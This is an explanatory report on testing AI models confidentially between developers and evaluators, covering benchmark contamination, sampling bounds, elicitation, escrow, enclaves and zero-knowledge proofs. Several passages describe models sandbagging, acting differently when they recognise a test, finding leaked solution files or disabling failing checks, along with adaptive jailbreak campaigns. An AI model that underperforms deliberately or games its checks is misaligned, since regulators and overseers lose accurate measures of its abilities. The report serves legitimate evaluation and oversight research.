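# Confidential testing of AI models between parties that do not trust each other

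## Why developers and testers each have something to protect

Confidential testing methods let an outside evaluator test an AI model while the developer keeps the model secret and the evaluator keeps the test secret. The evaluator may be a private auditor or a government institute, and some proposals extend the role to rival companies and rival states.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' scientific knowledge with two question sets that it developed privately, Chemistry QA and Biology QA. They cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. People with biology PhDs score 40 to 50% on the biology set. A model first beat them in 2024, and newer models score far higher. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all agreed to let the institute test their models before release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. This access does not normally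 include a copy of the model. A company can read any questions the institute types into its system, but if it sent the institute the model instead, it would lose control of its most valuable asset.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also see its internal computations. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Altering the file changes the hash, so two parties can compare hashes to confirm that they mean the same file without showing it. A secure enclave is an isolated, memory-encrypted part of a computer that even the computer's operator should be unable to read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement of which software an enclave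 is running, and the signature can be traced to a key inside the chip.

### What disclosure costs

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training. Companies and governments also increasingly treat the theft of weights as a national-security matter. Developers have other secrets to protect too. A competitor who learns a model's architecture (the type, number and size of its layers) or its training methods can reach the same performance with less computing power. Revealing the training data may expose the developer to copyright and privacy claims, and describing the safeguards helps people get round them. Evaluators who want to measure the upper limit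 of a dangerous ability also need a version of the model without safety training, which developers have the most reason to keep in-house.

Small disclosures also add up. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who can see a model's output probabilities, and not only its text, can work out some of its hidden dimensions. Evaluators have a good reason to ask for those probabilities, because they then need fewer repeated runs to get a precise score.

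An evaluator needs to keep its test questions secret because a developer that has seen them can train on them, by accident or on purpose, and the score then stops measuring ability. Some questions are also dangerous to publish. AISI sees the ability to build national-security information into tests as an advantage of state evaluators, and a leak would spread that information. A private auditor's business may also depend on its prompts. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that auditors could treat their prompts as intellectual property if they could keep them hidden.

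A developer that knows how a test is run can undermine it as much as one that knows the questions. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised official tests from the steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only then. An AI developer would hardly need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

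Leaked test tasks can also lower a score. A developer may prefer a low result on a test of dangerous knowledge, and if it knew the tasks, it could train its model to underperform on them or to behave safely on those tasks alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a main reason to hide evaluations.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. Let P(M) be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R(E) the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if P(M) ∩ R(E) is not empty. P(E) and R(M) are the same sets with the roles exchanged, and the problem is mutual if P(E) ∩ R(M) is not empty either. This second overlap can arise even though the developer doesn't need to read the evaluator's test questions. The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed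 bounds and protecting whatever it has received, and the easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions.

### Why the usual routes fail

Most outside evaluators reach a proprietary model through an API that the developer runs, so their prompts arrive on the developer's machines in readable form. Developers can promise not to log the prompts, and some offer certain customers a "zero data retention" option, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether outside evaluations use that option or whether anyone could verify it. In 2024, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and, as a precaution, kept their fully private set away from the company's API.

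Giving the evaluator the model's weights puts the developer at risk instead, because keeping them secret then depends on the evaluator's security as well as the developer's own. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for work that requires it, such as reading a model's internal activations, but they tend to have close ties to the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

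That leaves trust backed by contract. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, maintain that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outside prompts confidential. They write for Google DeepMind, which has an interest in making that claim. Still, most of the evidence on contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, comes from public benchmarks, which a developer can include without breaking any promise. It shows how contamination would affect a score, but not how often private arrangements fail to prevent it.

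### How far leaked tests distort scores

According to Trask and colleagues, Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they examined. Recent experiments contaminate models deliberately to measure the effect. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test portion of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored near the uncontaminated baseline. At about 100 copies, their scores rose sharply to the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, so the threshold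 of 100 copies may not apply to larger models.

When test questions leak later in training, much less material is needed to raise a score. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks, fewer than 4,000 extra examples in all. It averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the contaminated model scored 40% and the clean one 21.7%. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, but scored lower than the contaminated model on two of the six benchmarks.

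Commercial models also show signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used set of 500 programming problems drawn from public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over as many as 15 turns to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's identifying number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of this contamination and partly because 59.4% of the 138 hard problems that engineers reviewed had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

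Developers can also shape a score without seeing any leaked answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models' replies. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before its Llama 4 release, and the site let favoured companies publish their best result and withdraw the rest. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In a controlled experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes with those companies and had complained about its own treatment.

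The Arena case involves two problems that need different remedies. Hiding the prompts would stop a company from training on them, but not from submitting 27 variants and keeping the best, because that requires only the scores. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the site publish every result and cap the number of private variants.

Xiao and Cheng (2026) reach a less pessimistic conclusion than some other accounts in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions with their accuracy on paraphrases of the same questions. In models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, the gap averaged about 19 percentage points after correction. But when they ranked 47 public models by each set of questions, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation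 of 0.997. Most models seemed to have learned the benchmark questions to a similar degree, so their scores rose by similar amounts.

That is reassuring for someone choosing between products, but much less helpful to a regulator, who usually needs to know whether one model falls above or below a fixed line. A difference of 19 points can decide that. The 47 models are also older and open, and nothing suggests that their makers were trying to beat a particular test. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the ranking for one mathematics benchmark, one of them fell 17 places after the questions were paraphrased.

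OpenAI concluded that the field needs more privately written benchmarks. But a private benchmark keeps its value only while nobody at the tested company can read it, so using one to avoid contamination brings back the secrecy problem.

### The neglected half of the problem

Bucknall and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the research on outside evaluation asked how to give evaluators access to models without endangering the developer's secrets, and very little asked how to protect the evaluator. Among the main proposals they reviewed, one scheme for remote audits required the model's owner to read and approve all the audit code. Two schemes built on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs, assumed that the owner could see the whole audit. Another set of proposals, for deeper access, kept the model on the developer's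 own servers, where the developer could observe the test.

They attribute the imbalance partly to bargaining power. Outside evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away without losing anything. They add that a badly drafted legal duty to accept evaluations could shift the advantage to evaluators and put models at risk.

Bucknall and colleagues also answer two objections to keeping tests secret. The first is that evaluations should be open to public view, because secrecy lets poor evaluators hide poor work. They find this compelling, and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators and that tests in less sensitive fields could stay more open. The second is that developers know their models best and could help if they saw the method. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said its staff could have helped the auditors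 find more if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give evaluators information about the model without learning the test, though the evaluators will have to rediscover some of what the developer already knows.

That reply seems right when the developer and the evaluator might want different results. It is weaker when both want to find the worst behaviour, since a test also fails if it misses a dangerous ability because the evaluator set the model up badly. The claim of neglect was fair for the literature of the time, and the newest pilots partly address it.

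### From structured access to the pilots

Those pilots draw on two older ideas. Structured access means that a developer lets people use a model under controlled conditions instead of giving them a copy. Structured transparency, which Trask, Bluemke and colleagues set out in 2020, is broader. The parties decide in advance who may learn what from a flow of information, then enforce that decision by technical means. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents that framework as a way to combine existing privacy techniques. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has developed PySyft since 2017. The software runs computations on data that the owner does not share.

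The first uses protected only one side. Beers and Toner describe how, in 2023, outside researchers used OpenMined's tools to study recommendations on the French video site Dailymotion without seeing the underlying records. Dailymotion reviewed the researchers' code before running it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a two-sided trial in 2024. They worked with staff from Anthropic and the British institute to run a test inside an enclave, using the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as public stand-ins for the two sides' secrets. In August 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners announced a test with real secrets on both sides: a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model, and unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium, and from Singapore's AI safety institute.

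### Three relationships

The difficulty of confidential testing depends on who the two parties are. It is usually easiest between an auditor and a company. The auditor has no product that the weights would improve, so the company mainly fears carelessness or theft on the auditor's premises. Courts can enforce contracts between them, and they can often agree to trust the same chipmaker and cloud provider.

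A company that tests a rival's model can profit from almost anything it learns about how the model works, and it may also gain from a bad result. Companies already test rivals' models from the outside, as OpenAI did with models from Anthropic and Google in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. A test with deeper access would have to hide the model from a skilled observer and give outsiders some reason to believe a competitor's result.

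When the two parties are rival states, weights and test questions may both be state secrets, and the law offers little help because no court can readily compel either government to keep a promise. Relying on an enclave also means trusting that the chip's manufacturer and the computer's operator will not collude, as Trask and colleagues explain in their 2026 report. A government can hardly trust in that if the manufacturer answers to its rival.

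## Deciding what the test has to show

Before two parties argue about hardware or contracts, they need to agree on the property claim that the test should support. A property claim is a statement about what a finished model can do, cannot do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation, advises evaluators to begin with the decision that a test will inform and to ask which results would change the next step.

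The evidence a test must provide depends on the decision it will inform. A regulator that restricts any model able to break into a computer network needs only one convincing example of a break-in. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how often it gives dangerous advice. Enforcing a treaty that permits only models unable to help design a weapon requires evidence that a model lacks this ability, which no test can fully supply.

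### One success shows an ability

If a model completes a task once, it can do that task, even if it fails on other attempts, so the claim doesn't need a large sample. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such results as lower bounds, because the model can do at least this much and perhaps more.

A success counts only if the model achieved it through the ability being tested. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so the evaluator should choose a task that a model can rarely solve by guessing. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, lists other ways in which a model can succeed without the ability. It may look up the answers online, find a solution file that someone left in the test environment,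 or disable the checks that its code fails. Evaluators catch these shortcuts mainly by reading transcripts.

Reproducing a success also strengthens the evidence that the model has the ability. If a procedure wrongly reports a success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 1/ε, or about 100 for an error rate of 1% (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*).

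Anyone checking that a model succeeded in a confidential test needs the question, the answer and the log of what the model did. A developer that faces a restriction because of one success will probably ask for the same material, and the evaluator can't safely reuse a question the developer has seen. An evaluator who expects a dispute therefore needs spare questions of the same kind.

A demonstrated ability may not carry over to other settings. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. Evaluators can expect a similar score on further questions from that set, but the model may do better or worse on real attacks.

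### A sample limits the failure rate

A claim about how often a model fails needs a sample. The evaluator first defines a population of prompts, such as the medical questions that a chatbot's users send, then draws n prompts from it independently at random and counts the failures. A failure can be a harmful answer or a wrong one, as long as the parties agree on the definition beforehand.

Let p be the model's true failure rate on that population. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound from a run without failures, the evaluator finds the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

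(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 prompts and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one run in twenty would have no failures. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with a true rate of 0.5%, which fails to appear in about one in 150 runs of 1,000 trials.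 A run with no events can support only the claim that the rate is below a chosen tolerance.

Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on the harm and on how many people use the model. Over a million similar prompts, it would allow up to 3,000 failures. Showing a lower failure rate takes proportionally more prompts. To get a 95% upper bound of 1%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts without a failure. A bound of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

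Kaur compared eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have enough prompts for the 1% standard, but none has enough for one in 1,000, since the largest contains 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of getting through AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Kaur also disputes the claim that benchmarks are nearly worthless. A clean run on 520 prompts multiplies by almost 14 the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, though it multiplies by only 1.3 the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

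A buyer can easily read more into a hidden benchmark's grade than its sample supports. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons's test of how chatbots respond to dangerous or illegal requests. The official set contains 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard. To earn the top grade, "Excellent", a system must give violating answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts. But even a perfect run on one hazard, with no violating answers, shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. The grade accurately describes the system's answers to those 1,000 prompts, but a buyer could easily take it as a statement about all such prompts. A perfect run on the full set would lower the bound to about 0.025%, but this is an average over all 12 hazards and could conceal a higher rate in one of them.

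### What can weaken the bound

Test writers often produce a family of prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Because these prompts are not independent, 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent prompts by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 1,000 prompts count for about 294 and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur warns that using this adjusted number to calculate the bound is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly.

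Asking the same question several times creates a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which flagged four of 328 prompts. If the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the share flagged is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive answers, so the missing figure matters more to them.

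Grading errors also affect the bound. If a grader catches only half of the harmful answers, the bound from a clean run on 1,000 prompts rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. MLCommons uses a group of AI models as its grader, and Ghosh and colleagues consider grading errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They tuned the grader to avoid passing unsafe answers, so it tends to flag too many safe ones.

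A low overall failure rate may not account for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for calculating an upper bound on the combined probability of all failure types that have not appeared. The evaluator can recalculate the bound after every prompt and stop at any point without invalidating it. The researchers checked the method by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from 4,961 coding sessions whose failures they had already classified, so they could compute the true probability. Like the rule of three, the bound is valid only if the sessions come from the population that matters.

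The sampling bound also holds only if neither side has rigged the match between model and prompts. A developer could rig it with leaked prompts, and a rival company acting as evaluator could do so by filling a supposedly random sample with prompts it knew would cause failures. The parties can guard against both by fixing the model version, agreeing on the population of prompts, and only then drawing the sample through a random process that neither controls.

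### When an adversary chooses the prompts

A model that shows no failures on one population of prompts can still fail at any rate on another. In Kaur's extreme example, a model fails only on prompts that the test hardly ever samples but that users send almost all the time, so it passes the test and then fails nearly every user. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* accordingly calls for tests that represent a system's purpose and reflect real user interactions.

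Standard safety tests often don't do this. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad tests of resistance to attack. Kaur knows of no large public collection of genuine attacks to compare them with.

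Adversaries cause a deeper problem because they choose prompts deliberately rather than sampling them at random. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 makes a model give usable instructions for a weapon. A random test of 1,000 prompts will miss the failure about 99% of the time. But an attacker who finds such a prompt can send it repeatedly, and for that attacker the failure rate is close to 100%. Attackers also adjust each prompt based on the last answer and borrow tricks that worked on other models.

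MLCommons's prompts imitate users with little or basic knowledge of how to get around safeguards. Ghosh and colleagues state that an expert attacker who adapted to a specific model would get unsafe answers substantially more often. They report a preliminary study by PRISM Eval, a company that builds automated attacks, in which prompts succeeded 8% of the time at first and 78% after fewer than five rounds of improvement.

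Evaluators can still apply statistics to attacks if they count each campaign, rather than each prompt, as a trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last answer has, in Kaur's terms, run one trial. Independent trials require a fresh start, with a new operator or random seed and nothing carried over. If ten such campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of a campaign is about 26%. That bound applies only to attackers with the same skill, tools and time as the testers.

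### Why no test proves inability

"The model cannot do X" is a claim about every prompt, every tool that someone might connect to the model, and every course of further training. A test covers only a finite number of these combinations. If the model never succeeds, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right combination. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) notes that the strength of such a claim therefore depends on how much effort went into trying to elicit the ability.

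Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another group, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better supporting software, and its success rate rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. A regulator that relied on the first result would have concluded that the model was nearly harmless in this respect.

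*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a 2024 paper on arguing that a model could not carry out a hidden plan, describes the usual way to build an inability argument. Evaluators break the dangerous ability into smaller ones, set tasks for each, estimate from the results how likely the model is to have each one, and combine the estimates. A model that lacks any necessary smaller ability also lacks the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model can pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so a model that narrowly fails the tasks for every smaller ability might still have the dangerous one when given the right documents.

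A few claims that a model lacks an ability don't depend on tests. One can conclude from GPT-2's design and training data that it handles only text and so cannot process audio. *What Lies Beyond Perception* generalises this idea to any model that cannot tell two inputs apart. Such a model must respond to both in the same way, even when they require different answers. For example, a model that receives only the words of a document can't report the colour of the ink. These arguments are strong but rarely apply to the abilities that worry governments, such as writing attack code, which a model can express in ordinary text. They also require the developer to disclose the model's design, something it wants to keep secret.

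Evaluators can defend the narrower claim that attackers with a certain level of skill and resources could not get the model to do X. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this requires evaluators to be better than the attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. They may be better if they have something the attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further. They can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state. The argument also fails if the weights leak, because the attackers then have the same advantages. The case for the claim therefore depends partly on keeping the weights secret, which is also in the developer's commercial interest.

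In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the UK's AI Security Institute says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

### How hard the evaluator tried

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability during a test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists the main methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, and building scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or calls it repeatedly. The institute said it was still a long way from eliciting as much as a well-motivated person could.

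Elicitation can also inflate a score. If evaluators adjust their prompts on the same questions that they use for the final result, the prompts may suit only those questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends three separate sets and gives a rule of thumb for their sizes: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. On a secret benchmark of 500 questions, this split leaves only 100 to 150 for the final test, and a clean run on 150 gives an upper bound of about 2%.

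It also takes several rounds, and between rounds the evaluator has to read the model's answers to see what went wrong. A sealed test that runs once and releases only a score prevents this. The parties can settle on the method in advance using a different model, or they can let the evaluator see some of the answers, though the developer then exposes more.

The developer's willingness to help depends on what the score will be used for. When customers will see the result, the developer gains from a high score and will readily supply its best prompts, tools and settings. The risk is then an inflated score, as when Meta tried many private variants on Chatbot Arena. Under a legal limit on dangerous abilities, a low score is better for the developer, which can get one without cheating by leaving the safeguards on, providing few tools, or withholding the prompts that work best.

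The UK institute asks for a version of the model without safety training, the ability to train the model further, and regular discussions with the developer's staff who know the model best. Evaluators should treat the staff's advice cautiously when the developer's right to sell the model depends on a low score. A result that goes against the developer's interest is more credible than one that suits it. NAAIMES recommends checking results against the scores that developers publish, because a large gap may mean that the evaluator received a badly configured copy. A gap could also mean that the developer presents its model as strong to customers and weak to regulators.

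An evaluator can also measure how well its own elicitation works. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the evaluator tries its method on a model known to have the ability and records how often it succeeds. The evaluator also needs to know how often the method appears to succeed on an acceptable model. In Kaur's illustration, a method succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and appears to succeed 10% of the time on an acceptable one. A single failure then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the second rate were 85%, a failure would reduce those odds by only a third. Kaur notes that laboratories often have suitable reference models but almost never report these rates. Readers need both rates to judge how much a negative result means.

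### Models that deliberately underperform

A low score is even harder to interpret when a model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team tried to identify models that another team had prepared to hide their abilities. Prompting did not reliably reveal the hidden abilities. Further training on the task did so consistently, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so the team raised false alarms when it treated a higher score as proof of sandbagging.

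These false alarms matter less if a regulator only wants to know how capable a model is, because the score after training is useful whether or not the model was hiding anything. But if the regulator wants to punish a developer for concealment, a higher score is weak evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the more promising methods, which include studying a model's internals, need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. The researchers' account, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, cautions that the exercise used too few models to estimate detection rates and covered only tasks with clear right answers.

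A model may also behave differently when cues in a prompt suggest a test, and NAAIMES warns that a model may have recognised the test even if it never mentions doing so.

### What secrecy costs

All of this depends on the test measuring the right thing, which researchers call construct validity. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder for anyone else to judge. A biology test might consist of textbook trivia that has little to do with making a weapon, or its answer key might contain errors that lower every model's score. NAAIMES tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, and OpenAI's reviewers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its problems. Users of a hidden benchmark see only a score, so they have to trust the people who wrote the questions.

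That objection also applies to grading. MLCommons keeps its grader confidential because a developer that had it could use it to filter its model's answers and get a perfect score without making the model equally safe. But the test's makers consider the grader the part most prone to error, so outsiders can't examine the part that most needs checking. A company that receives a poor grade can't easily tell whether its model or the grader failed.

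Evaluators can publish a good deal without revealing their questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends describing how the evaluator created and validated a sensitive dataset, and adding artificial examples where possible. Evaluators can also report the number of prompts, the number of failures, how closely the prompts resemble one another, and the grader's error rate. This information is enough for a reader to work out most of the uncertainty, and because it doesn't reveal any questions, secrecy is a poor reason to omit it. Yet across nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

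Sample questions are useful only if they resemble the hidden ones. MLCommons drew its practice and official sets at random from the same pool and published 10% of the practice set. An outsider who reads those 1,200 prompts therefore learns something about the quality of the official set, and would learn much less if MLCommons had picked its best prompts to publish. The practice prompts also help to detect contamination, since a developer that trained on them should score better on them than on the official set.

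The usual reply to the objection about the questions themselves is independent review. ISED suggests giving the public a general description, trusted bodies such as governments more detail, and the developer detailed findings. Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain secret test sets and that outside reviewers assess whether a test's design can support the claim. The UK institute sends its methods and draft reports to its research directors and external advisers before it receives the model, which also prevents the institute from changing its standard after seeing the score. Such review answers much of the objection, but a few approved reviewers may share blind spots and will find fewer mistakes than the public would.

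Evaluators can also publish a benchmark once they retire it. If they release a hash of the file before the test, readers can later check the published questions against it. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to rotate into its official set and has the right to release its prompts publicly. Publication lets outsiders find errors, and expecting it makes evaluators more careful. But it comes too late to help someone who had to act on the original score, and it won't work for questions that contain dangerous information, which may have to stay secret indefinitely. Independent review is the only outside check on those questions.

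The table lists what each claim requires. Each result applies only to the version that the evaluator tested, because later training or new tools can change the result.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | One success, checked for luck, leaked answers and shortcuts | Black-box access, with the answer and log available to whoever checks the success |
| The model fails at most p of the time on a defined population of prompts | About 3/p independent random prompts with no failures, or more if some fail, and a grader with a known error rate | Black-box access to a fixed version, with the prompts hidden from the developer |
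| Attackers of a given skill rarely succeed | Repeated attack campaigns, each starting afresh, by testers at least as skilled | Black-box access over many rounds, with safeguards on |
| People with given skills and resources could not get the model to do X | Documented elicitation that fails on this model but succeeds on a reference model that has the ability | A version without safety training, tools, and permission to train the model further; access to internals may help |
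| The model cannot do X under any conditions | No finite test is enough; in rare cases, an argument from the model's design | Details of the architecture and training data |

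## Choosing where the model and the test meet

When a prompt reaches a model, whoever controls the computer can normally read both. The parties therefore have to agree on whose computer to use, or find a way to run the test so that the computer's owner learns nothing. Their choice also limits which claims about the model's properties they can test.

### The developer's interface, under contract

The cheapest option is for the evaluator to send its prompts to the developer's interface under a contract that forbids the developer from logging them. The evaluator sees only the answers and pays for little besides the queries, which developers sometimes subsidise.

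The developer could break the contract by keeping the prompts, or it could answer them with a different model from the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every model version an arbitrary identifier, so that people can compare tests without learning how the model works. But the developer would assign the identifiers and could give two models the same one. The evaluator can also cheat by using output probabilities to work out hidden details of the model. Bucknall and colleagues would handle that through legal agreements, or perhaps through software that detects the systematic query patterns such an attack needs. That software would have to examine the prompts, which would undermine the promise not to read them.

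An evaluator can rarely prove a breach. It can hold back some of its questions and later check whether the developer's next model does unusually well on the ones it sent, but by then any leaked questions have lost their value.

Even in this arrangement, a single success on a dangerous task is convincing evidence that the model has the ability, because a developer who was watching and wanted to hide it would have prevented the success. A run in which the model does nothing dangerous is weaker evidence that it is safe, since the developer could have recognised the test and answered with a more cautious model.

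### Evaluators on the developer's premises

Evaluators can also work inside the developer's building. The developer can then give them the deeper access that thorough elicitation needs, and no copy of the weights has to leave. With that access, evaluators can test claims about what a skilled attacker could get the model to do.

The evaluators still enter their questions on the developer's machines, so the developer can read the questions and watch the method develop. The evaluators can limit the harm by bringing only questions they are ready to retire. The developer, in turn, risks visitors remembering what they learn about the model's design, especially if they are a rival's engineers. Testing this way mainly requires skilled people's time on both sides.

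### A neutral third party

In an escrow arrangement, the developer gives its model to a third party, and the evaluator gives the same party its questions. The third party runs the test, reports the agreed result, and deletes the model and the questions. Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, already does something similar with less security. Competitors submit models, and the site scores them on hidden data.

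A human intermediary can read the model's answers and adjust the prompts over several rounds. An intermediary with enough expertise can test almost any claim that the evaluator could test with direct access to the model. The intermediary also needs computers powerful enough to run the model and security at least as good as the developer's. Large models often depend on software built for the developer's own machines, so moving one to the intermediary's computers may take considerable engineering.

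The third party could instead send an inspector to the developer's data centre to set up the test and make sure the logs and questions are deleted afterwards. That avoids moving the model, but the inspector has to supervise machines that the developer built and knows far better than the inspector does.

Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulty because developers would have to give up some control. They add that the intermediary must be trustworthy and unbiased. The intermediary would be an attractive target, since a single break-in or dishonest employee could expose both the model and the test. Deletion is hard to verify because searching one computer can't show that nobody made a copy elsewhere. Both sides would therefore depend partly on contracts with heavy penalties.

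### A secure enclave

In a secure enclave, hardware does the intermediary's job and releases only the agreed result. Anthropic describes its own version, Confidential Inference, as tools for processing encrypted data and showing that only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read it. The company wants to use them to protect its model weights and its users' data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes enclaves as fast but points out that users have to trust the hardware vendor and the enclave's implementation. Someone who found a flaw in the hardware or the implementation could read the secrets or forge a result. Enclaves work best for fixed benchmarks, since a sealed test leaves little room for elicitation. The 2024 trial with GPT-2 could run only benchmarks and, as Bucknall and colleagues note, revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

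### How a zero-knowledge proof supports a score

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer keeps the model, runs the test itself and then proves that it did the arithmetic honestly. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply this to test scores. In their notation, f is the model's architecture and W its weights. The procedure goes as follows:

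1. The developer publishes H(W), a hash of the weights. This is a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. Software turns the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that every correct run must satisfy. From the circuit it produces a proving key for the developer and a verification key for everyone else: Setup(1^λ, W, f) → (pk, vk), where λ sets the level of security.
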